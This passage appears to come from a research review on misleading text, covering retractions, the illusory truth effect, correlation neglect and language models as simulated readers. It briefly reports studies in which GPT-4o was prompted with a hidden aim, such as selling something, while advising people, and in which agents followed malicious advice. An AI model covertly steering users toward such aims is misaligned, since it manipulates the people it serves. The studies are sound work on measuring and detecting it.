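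Readers may have doubted the experimenters and thought there was some chance that the verdict was relevant after all. A relevant positive verdict should raise the estimate from 50% to about 67%, so a leftover of 1.3 points implies a doubt of about 8%. For the same doubt to leave 4.2 points after a story, the story would have to move estimates by about 54 points when it was relevant, which is impossible because an estimate that starts at 50% can move by at most 50 points. A source model can reproduce the result only if a good story also makes people doubt the retraction more, and nothing in the model explains why it would.

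Musolff and colleagues propose instead that a story makes people imagine similar companies, which shifts their starting belief before they weigh the evidence. On this account, when people learn that the story is irrelevant, they discard the evidence but keep the shift. Consistent with this, the effect persisted when participants knew before reading a story that it concerned another company, so they had nothing to retract. Participants also reported imagining the company more vividly after irrelevant stories than after bare verdicts, and their tone of voice when describing it followed the story's direction more closely.

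Stories written in neutral language left 1.7 points, compared with 0.8 for bare verdicts. This difference was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that positive or negative content drives the effect. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 2.4, so it reaches the 2.4-point difference found for ordinary written stories in the main experiment. Neutral stories may well have a weaker effect, but the experiment doesn't show that they have none.

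### Scoring a text that corrects itself

A score for a text that makes a false claim and later corrects it should measure the reader's belief after each statement. Suppose the closet in the newspaper example was empty. The false report lowers the reader's log score by 0.29. The retraction raises it to 0.06 below its starting value, so the reader would have been slightly better off without either message. If 40% of readers never reach the correction, the average loss is 0.15.

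The ratio for the retraction should reflect how much readers trust it. A vague note that an article "has been updated" is weaker evidence than an explanation of what went wrong. If the explanation shows that the original report was about a different warehouse, the source model returns the reader's belief to 0.20 and the loss to zero. The experiments with stories suggest that the model overestimates the correction when the false passage was vivid and took a side. A modeller could add a leftover shift measured on readers of similar texts. The 4.2 points from invented companies shouldn't be applied to news or medical advice, where the effect may be larger or smaller.

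The modeller also has to choose which beliefs to score. In a consistent Bayesian model, someone who stops believing there was paint in the closet also has less reason to blame the warehouse's owner. Real readers may accept that the closet was empty and still blame the owner, so a score that covers only the corrected fact can miss the harmful belief. It would also rate a bare denial the same as an equally trusted correction that names the real cause, although the second did far more to change what the students concluded about the fire.

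## Repetition and belief

Repeating a claim can also make it seem more true, even without new evidence. This is called the illusory truth effect. Studies of it use plausible but obscure statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" (true) and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (false). Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). College students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Some statements came up again in later sessions, and the students grew more confident that those were true, whether or not they were. Their ratings of the other statements didn't change.

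### The size of the effect

Researchers measure the effect either as the change in people's ratings of a statement from the first encounter to the second, or as the gap between ratings of repeated and new statements. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations for the change and 0.5 for the gap.

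Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, pooled the raw data from 59 studies with 12,249 participants. When people had to answer "true" or "false", having encountered a statement before multiplied the odds that they would answer "true" by 1.87. Someone who called half of the new statements true would therefore call 65% of the repeated ones true. On rating scales, repetition raised ratings by 8% of the scale's length.

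The effect of repetition on belief varies widely between studies. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, had 165 people judge obscure statements that looked like Instagram posts. If people had read a statement a few minutes earlier, the odds that they judged it true were 6.94 times higher, and showing the number of likes didn't weaken the effect. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, found much smaller effects among 296 Americans. On a scale from 1 to 6, seeing a statement once before raised average truth ratings from 2.80 to 2.95 for false trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for equally plausible conspiracy theories.

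Repetition also makes false news seem more accurate. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested this with actual fake-news headlines, shown as they had appeared on Facebook. A single exposure had this effect both in the same session and a week later, even when the headline carried a label warning that fact-checkers disputed it.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) reported that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted people's knowledge, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Researchers had assumed that repetition would not sway people who knew better. Knowledge may still help, since Stump and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that people rely on repetition most when they lack relevant knowledge or struggle to recall it.

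*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) tested the effect of further repetition by showing people trivia statements up to 27 times in one session. A week later, 51 people in one experiment and 57 in another rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6.

| Earlier showings | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
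|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Hassan and Barber conclude that perceived truth rises with the logarithm of the number of showings. A logarithmic curve did fit better than a straight line, but the average ratings level off even faster than a logarithm. In the second experiment, 27 showings raised ratings twice as much as one showing did. A logarithmic curve through the first two points would put the gain from 27 showings at nearly five times the gain from one.

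### When repetition makes people more sceptical

Some people respond in the opposite way to these averages. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment with highly implausible statements. Repetition moved 53% of participants towards believing them and left 19% unchanged, while the other 28% became more certain that the statements were false. Chance probably accounts for some of the 28%, because each person rated a limited number of statements.

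Lesche and Stump's analysis separates lasting differences between people from this kind of noise. The effect of repetition varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.67 around an average of 0.63, both in log odds. If these effects follow a bell curve, repetition makes about 17% of people less likely to answer "true". The effect varied much less between statements.

Readers may also become suspicious if they notice the repetition. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. Repetition had two opposing effects. It made the claim more believable, but it also looked like an attempt to persuade, which lowered trust in the speaker and belief in the claim. In other settings,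 repetition may increase trust, judging by the title of a 2025 report of four experiments, *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*.

### What a repeat is worth as evidence

Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior probability of 0.20, and thinks a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43. If the same writer then repeats the claim, the probability should stay at about 0.43. A writer who believes the claim will probably repeat it whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio for the repeat, given the first report, is close to 1. The ratio may be slightly higher than 1 because a writer who was wrong might have noticed the error before repeating it.

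Two more reports from independent sources would each multiply the odds by three, giving odds of 6.75 and a probability of 0.87. But sources often overlap. Suppose an outlet doing its own reporting would publish the claim 60% of the time if it was true and 20% if it was false, and each later outlet has a 50% chance of copying the first. Once the first has published the claim, a later outlet would publish it 80% of the time if it was true and 60% if it was false, so its report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33.

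| Times the reader sees the claim | One writer repeats it | Later outlets may copy the first | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

A reader who mistakes one writer's three statements of a claim for three independent reports will assign the claim a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.43. If the claim is false, the reader's log score falls by 1.82 instead of 0.34.

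Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2017), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by giving people messages that partly repeated the same underlying information. They estimated where each person's belief fell on a scale from 0 (the correct belief) to 1 (the belief that ignores the overlap). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent ones. When people earned nearly twice as much on average, the median for overlapping messages was still 0.65.

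If that figure carried over to the reader above, three statements from one writer would leave them at about 0.73. It may not, because the size of the mistake depended on the task. The median was 0.39 in another version of the experiment and zero in a simpler one. According to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, most participants had the mathematical skills to get the right answer, and drawing their attention to the overlap had large effects. Readers might therefore do better if an article says that its sources all rely on the same press release.

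### Why repetition is persuasive

Correlation neglect can't fully explain the illusory truth effect. If each showing counted as a new piece of evidence and multiplied the odds by 1.87, nine earlier showings would multiply them by about 280, raising a 50% belief to 99.6%. Real ratings level off long before that. Most participants also had little reason to treat a second showing as evidence, since they had only rated how interesting the statements were.

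Psychologists most often explain the effect by processing fluency, meaning how easily people take in a statement. Repetition increases fluency, and people take fluency as a sign of truth. Other things that increase fluency, such as a clear font or easily understood speech, also make statements seem truer. Lesche and Stump cite a finding that the effect is reliable only when people judge repeated and new statements together, as one would expect if they notice how easy a statement feels compared with the others.

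Fluency may change people's answers more than their beliefs. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses response times and attributes the effect partly to quicker reading and faster accumulation of information in the statement's favour, and partly to a bias towards one answer. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) adds that familiarity can make people like something more or consider it more important, and that most studies don't check whether repetition affects judgements of truth in particular.

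Relying on familiarity can also be reasonable. There are many ways to get a fact wrong, so any particular error may circulate less than the truth. If a reader has met 30% of the true claims on a subject and 15% of the false ones, recognising a claim should double the odds that it is true. This is compatible with the fluency account, since ease of processing could be how people recognise what they have met before. It also fits evidence, cited by Stump and colleagues, that people rely less on repetition when they expect falsehoods. But this reasoning doesn't justify the effect when researchers choose which statements to repeat or have told participants that the source is unreliable.

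A third account concerns what comes to mind when people judge a claim. Suppose someone reads three reports about a closet. One says it held paint, and the person reads that report three times. The other two say it was empty, and the person reads each of them once. If every reading leaves its own memory and one comes to mind at random, the person will recall the paint 60% of the time, although only one of the three reports mentioned it. This can happen even if the person knows they read the same report three times.

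Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann, in *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, found that selective recall can distort beliefs. They showed people news about imaginary companies, always pairing the same news with the same story and image. New items reminded people of matching earlier ones, which made them overreact to the latest news. This supports the idea that people judge from a biased sample of memories, although the experiment tested the effect of cues, not of repeating a single claim.

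The Bounded Pragmatic Listener includes a memory sample of this kind. Apart from the effects of emotion and recency, *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* gives a claim a weight of 1 + ln(1 + r), where r is the number of repetitions. The weight rises from 1 for a new claim to 1.69 after one repetition and 3.30 after nine, which is roughly the right shape. However, the paper has repetition increase the likelihood of the claim given that it is *false*, which by Bayes' rule should make readers believe it less. The formula also divides by the probability of recalling each claim, which on average cancels the extra weight. The test on PolitiFact claims used the number of unfavourable ratings in the speaker's record instead of measuring repetition.

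### Repetition in a listener model

In basic RSA, repeating a sentence doesn't change the listener's beliefs, because the repetition makes the utterance longer without changing its literal meaning. But a modeller can accidentally introduce correlation neglect by treating each repetition as an independent choice by the speaker. Suppose the flatmate says "Alex ate some of the cookies" three times after Alex has eaten all four. If the modeller updates L1 separately after each sentence, the probability of "all four" falls to 0.0027 instead of 0.0625, and the log score drops by 4.32 instead of 1.16. If a long answer makes the same point in the introduction, body and conclusion, this error could make up most of its score.

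The model must therefore recognise when two sentences make the same claim. *BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can find what biases readers of news. Its human annotators mark claims that an article repeats, whether word for word or reworded, but not topics it merely returns to. These labels identify repetition but don't measure how much it changes readers' beliefs.

A simple model could keep evidence and familiarity separate:

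ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + k × ln(LR) + f × ln(n)

Here LR is the likelihood ratio of one report, k is the number of sources the reader thinks are independent, n is the number of times they have met the claim, and f is the strength of familiarity. An ideal Bayesian reader who hears one writer three times has k = 1 and, if familiarity carries no information, f = 0, so the probability is 0.43. If a second encounter multiplies the odds by 1.87, as in Lesche and Stump's data, f is about 0.9 and the probability is 0.67. This is probably too high for many texts, since it treats people's answers as their beliefs and relies on data mostly about trivia. The model would also need to lower trust in the writer if the repetition looks like an attempt to persuade, since trust fell for some of Koch and Zerback's readers in that case.

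A listener model that starts each conversation from the same prior will miss the effects of repetition across conversations. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed data from 567 people and found the illusory truth effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month. To capture this, the model would need to record which claims a user has already met, how long ago, and whether the user still remembers the source. Someone who reads a chatbot's claim on Monday and forgets where it came from may treat the same chatbot's answer on Friday as independent confirmation. The same can happen if the user reads a website without realising that the chatbot wrote it.

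Repetition strengthens belief in true claims as well as false ones, so it isn't misleading in itself and can improve a reader's log score. Its effect on paltering is less clear, because people in the experiments on trivia, headlines and conspiracy theories rated the repeated statement, not what it implied. Someone who hears three times that Alex ate some of the cookies may become surer that Alex ate at least one, but no surer that any are left.

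## Language models as simulated listeners

Someone has to specify every part of a hand-built listener. The cookie game needs five states, three utterances, a prior and fifteen judgements about which utterance is true in which state. For an article that bears on twenty yes-or-no facts, a table of these judgements would have about a trillion entries, because it would pair every possible state with every selection of facts to mention. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* describes applying RSA to naturally occurring text as still at an early stage. Part of the reason, according to *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), is that modellers struggle to specify the alternatives and the basic listener outside small games.

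A large language model can help estimate a listener's beliefs in two ways. The simpler is to show it the text and ask what a reader would now believe, as Abdulhai and colleagues did to estimate belief misalignment. The other is to keep RSA's formulas and use the language model only for their inputs. The modeller asks it which utterances are true in each state (L0), how likely a speaker is to say each one (S1) and how likely each state was before the utterance (the prior), then computes the listener's beliefs (L1). Asking directly works for any text but hides the assumptions behind the answer.

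### Asking what a reader would believe

Modellers who ask directly about a listener's belief do so in different ways. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (October 2026), some automated tests of persuasion use the simulated reader's own report of its belief, while others use a second model's verdict or a model trained on human judgements. Wording also affects the answers. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (August 2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and confirm whether a reply changed it. Every model was more resistant to persuasion when asked to judge as an outside observer than when asked to play the person who posted.

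A modeller can also use the prompt to set how much the simulated reader trusts the text. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (July 2025) simulated a "gullible reader" of detective stories by telling o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to predict the culprit after each paragraph as if the events were real, ignoring possible misdirection. This one-sentence instruction specifies a credulous listener, but the listener's alpha and prior cannot be inspected directly.

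Models asked directly tend to get the direction of an inference right but its size wrong. In *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Mühlenbernd compared three models with 371 people who rated speakers in short dialogues. In one dialogue, the owner of a stolen bicycle says it cost either "$500" or "about $500". People rated precise speakers as more competent, especially when precision mattered, as it does to an insurance agent. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects found in people, but the sizes were off by an average of 39%, 54% and 148% respectively.

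Telling the models to consider what the speaker might know and want reduced the error to 31% for Claude and 85% for Gemini, and left it about the same for GPT-4o mini. A worked example that mentioned a more exact alternative raised the error to 72% for Claude and 209% for Gemini. The example also included a rating, which may have influenced the answers, so this is weak evidence that considering alternatives increases the error.

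### Computing L1 from a model's answers

*On the Same Wavelength?* tested the more elaborate method with a party game. One player knows a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a clue to help another player guess it. When the target was 70 and the clue was "early winter", people guessed 76 on average. The researchers recruited 708 people and collected 40 guesses for each of 100 clues. For the simulated listener, they used a language model's guesses as L0. The model also wrote one alternative clue for each possible number, and the researchers computed L1 with an alpha of 1, a uniform prior and no utterance costs.

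Without RSA, the strongest models, all from 2025 or earlier, guessed about as accurately as people, and their guesses correlated above 0.9 with people's averages. Computing L1 didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suggest that the models' guesses were already too concentrated on a few numbers for Bayes' rule to shift them much, whereas people's guesses were more spread out. Such overconfidence would distort a log score. If people give the true state a probability of 0.05 and the simulated reader gives it 0.001, the score exaggerates the harm by 3.9 nats.

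The researchers also suggest that the models had already drawn the pragmatic inference. If so, computing L1 counts the inference twice. Suppose a modeller asks for a literal listener's belief after "some", and the language model returns L1's probability of 0.0625 for "all four". Using that value as L0 in the formulas reduces it to 0.019, and the flatmate's remark then lowers the log score by 2.34 instead of 1.16.

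### A listener that disagrees with its own speaker

Asking only whether each sentence is true in each state avoids this double counting. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) used this method to test whether a model's answers as a listener follow from its answers as a speaker. The test was based on a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, since people often don't know that it is raining. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that you believe it.

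The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Like people, the models overall rated such sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentences more often, by 53 points with reasoning and 40 without.

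The models therefore responded to what the speaker was doing as well as to the words. To find out whether they got there by reasoning about the speaker, the researchers described 12 situations that a character called Robin might be in, and four things she might say. These were that something is so, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, and Moore's kind of sentence. The models then answered separately in each role:

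- As L0, they said whether each sentence was true in each situation.
- As S1, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each sentence in a given situation.
- As L1, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to be in each situation, given what she had said.

If the listener L1 is derived from the speaker S1, it should accept only situations in which S1 would say the sentence. For Moore's sentence, this held throughout in only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The usual error was to accept too many situations. With reasoning on, the models as listeners accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, they accepted 2% to 34%.

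In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but doesn't believe it. For example, Robin has seen the safety inspections of a glass skywalk and still expects it to give way. As speakers, most of the models had Robin say that the skywalk isn't safe, and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." As listeners interpreting the sentence they had ruled out, they still treated it as possible that Robin was in this situation.

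Here the listener's answer seems better than the speaker's, at least if people may assert whatever their evidence supports. An L1 computed from the model's own S1 would have ruled out a sensible interpretation. Consistency between listener and speaker also doesn't make a simulated reader realistic, because people's interpretations don't always match how people speak. Cremers and colleagues found such a mismatch in their lunch surveys.

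Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a learned rule about Moore's paradox. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. The contrast between "some" and "all" is just as familiar from linguistics textbooks, so a model that interprets the flatmate's remark correctly may still misread an ordinary paragraph.

### Judging better than writing

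A language model can write carefully without reading carefully. Sieker and Zarrieß, in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (April 2026), tested 14 models as both speakers and listeners on the same items. One task used questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" The speaker had to reject the assumption, and the listener had to judge whether an answer rejected it. Another task depended on small words, as in "the sun" and "a sun", and a third on whether a conclusion followed from some statements.

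Many models did better as listeners than as speakers. On one set of false assumptions, Mistral-7B was right 2% of the time as a speaker and over 30% as a listener. On the task with the small words, Qwen3-14B scored 56 points higher as a listener. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the strongest models tested, did better as speakers on that task. Both chose the right word every time, but GPT-5 judged only 86% of the sentences correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 82%.

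Success in one role often didn't predict success in the other on the same item. GPT-4o chose the right small word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and 100% of the items it had judged incorrectly.

These results don't establish that models reliably read better than they write and could therefore catch their own misleading phrasing. In the task with false assumptions, the speaker had to notice the assumption, but the researchers told the listener what it was. Someone reading a misleading article wouldn't be told. The tasks also didn't cover implicature, and the models judged whether wording was appropriate or a conclusion valid, not what a reader would come to believe.

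### Advice from someone with a motive

The best comparison of the two methods with human answers comes from research on vigilance. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (October 2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had used with people, in which an adviser may earn a reward for a recommendation. They asked each model how good the recommended option was. They also asked how much it trusted each adviser and how attractive each reward was, and put those ratings into Oktar and colleagues' Bayesian model. The table shows how closely the models' direct answers and the Bayesian model's results correlate with people's answers.

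| Model | Asked directly | Computed from the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| o1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Among the ten models, all now old, asking directly worked at least as well as computing the answer for the four large models without built-in reasoning. Computing the answer worked better for the three small models and for two of the three reasoning models, so a modeller can't settle on one method in advance.

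The models did much worse on real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. The correlation between the models' opinions of the products and the Bayesian model's predictions never exceeded 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31.

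No people rated these advertisements, so the result doesn't show that people would be more vigilant. Every segment was sponsored, so incentives may have varied less than in the scenarios, which alone could lower the correlation. Still, misleading text outside experiments looks more like a sponsored video than a scenario that states the adviser's bonus.

Newer models also follow bad advice when they act as agents. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Robinson and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, to find a safe download, choose among online listings that included a scam, or pick a safe fix for faulty code. GPT-5 gave advice at each step. The models solved about 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice.

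When asked, the models could tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious adviser's recommended actions at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues therefore built a "vigilance harness", in which the model chooses an action without seeing the advice and separately rates the recommended action. If the rating is v, the harness treats (1 + v) ÷ 2 as the likelihood that a helpful adviser would recommend the action, and uses Bayes' rule to update its trust in the adviser. It then weighs that trust against the model's own success rate.

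With the harness, the models solved about 67% of the tasks under malicious advice and 74% under helpful advice. Both figures are close to what they achieved alone, so the harness worked mostly by ignoring the adviser. This happens because trust begins at 0.5 and a single recommendation rated 0.54 raises it only to 0.57, still below a typical model's own success rate of about 0.7.

The models judged advice well when asked about it separately, which is the more useful finding for simulating a reader. Whether asking separately makes the simulated reader more realistic depends on the people it represents. The study had no human participants, and real readers often don't consider a writer's motives unless prompted.

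### What the simulated reader knows and remembers

A language model has usually been trained on far more text than the person it simulates has read. If that text showed that the tablet in the headache article causes nausea, the model has to set this information aside when predicting what a reader of the article would believe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (February 2026) tested a related skill in 41 open-weight models, using stories in which a character may not know where something now is. People correctly predicted where the character would look about 83% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best model. If a model's predictions draw on information the reader lacks, the simulated reader will seem harder to mislead than real readers, and the score will be too lenient.

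Giving a language model more detail about a reader may not help it simulate that reader. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues gave six models the demographic details and personality traits of 391 people in the UK (*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, July 2026). All six failed to reproduce those people's initial opinions on basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. It is therefore better to measure readers' priors and supply them than to have the language model guess them.

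Language models also differ from human listeners in memory. A model with a whole article in its input has equal access to the false claim and its correction, and in a new conversation it usually has access to neither. It won't retain a claim but lose its source unless the modeller writes that into the instructions. Perfect recall might not remove the continued influence effect, since the students Johnson and Seifert tested also remembered the correction, but there is no reason to expect the effect to be the same size.

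Repetition can even move a simulated listener too much. Moore, Goodman and colleagues, in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (June 2026), compared a persuader that made real arguments with one that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". On average, the repeated sentence shifted the beliefs of language models playing the listener more than the arguments did. In one case the repeated sentence shifted belief by 89 points out of 100, and the arguments shifted it by less than one. The researchers didn't try the repeated sentence on people, but an effect that large would far exceed any found in experiments on illusory truth.

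### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes a text and simulates its reader, it may misjudge the wording in the same way both times. *On the Same Wavelength?* is one of the few papers to measure this. Qwen3 32B wrote clues with and without RSA. With RSA, it chose from 32 candidate clues, favouring those from which a simulated listener would guess the right number. Qwen, another model and people then guessed from the same clues. The table shows their average error on the scale from 0 to 100.

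| Who wrote the clues | Qwen guesses | Llama 3 70B guesses | People guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Qwen with RSA | 7.7 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen with step-by-step reasoning and RSA | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| People | 9.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

RSA made Qwen's clues easier for people to understand. Qwen's RSA clues worked better than human-written clues when Qwen did the guessing, but worse when people did. The three kinds of reader nearly agreed about Qwen's ordinary clues, but differed more about those a simulated listener had helped to choose. Using Llama as the reader instead of Qwen reduced the difference from people's results but did not eliminate it.

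The design may exaggerate the difference, because only five people guessed from each of Qwen's clues, which adds noise to the human errors, and the human clues were the best of several. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution in training a model to lower its misleadingness score. Like RSA here, such training favours text that the simulated reader interprets correctly, whether or not people do.

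### Comparing simulated readers with real ones

A simulated reader needs the same test as a hand-built one. It should predict the beliefs of new readers of new texts more accurately than both L0 and a baseline reader whose beliefs never change. The texts should be true and concern matters where the facts are known, and some should be misleading and others not. People would state how probable they think each possible state is, before and after reading. At best, the simulated reader would match people about as well as one group of people matches another. Some of the texts should come from the model that the score will be used on, to expose any blind spots that model shares with the simulated reader.

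Nobody seems to have published such a study by early December 2026. The nearest is *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, March 2026), in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for practical advice, for example on investing or loneliness. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as selling something. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Language models' predictions of how far each person's belief would move correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently predicted too much or too little change. The verdicts from prompts designed to detect manipulation didn't correlate with the size of the change.

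A correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 accounts for 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some of the remaining variation is noise in how people use a slider, so predictions of a text's average effect could be better than this. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, April 2026) compared averages, using 522 people's responses to political headlines with or without an AI-generated accuracy label. Across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label, the labels' effects on GPT-5.2's ratings correlated at 0.86 with their effects on people's ratings. The correlation for the small model Llama 3.2 3B was also fairly high, at 0.72, but the labels affected its ratings far too strongly, explaining about 17% of the variation in them, compared with 0.3% for people.

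Pohl and colleagues compared each of their 391 participants with a simulated counterpart. The models were given the person's real starting opinion, and their predictions of that person's opinion after three online comments were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated readers changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A score based on them could therefore show a slight shift in every reader when only a few readers were badly misled and the rest were unaffected.

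Moore and colleagues tried to improve the simulated reader by keeping its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that each argument raises or lowers. Repetition alone did not persuade this listener. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary language model. But another language model assigned these scores, so they may not match human judgments. Compared with the beliefs of 76 people on a single topic, the network's predictions had an average error of 0.143, barely better than the ordinary model's 0.145.

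All four studies measured opinions or ratings of headlines, so none shows whether a simulated reader can predict the false belief that a true statement creates. A study testing this on 100 short texts could use about 700 people, roughly the number the Wavelength study needed to get 40 guesses for each of 100 clues.
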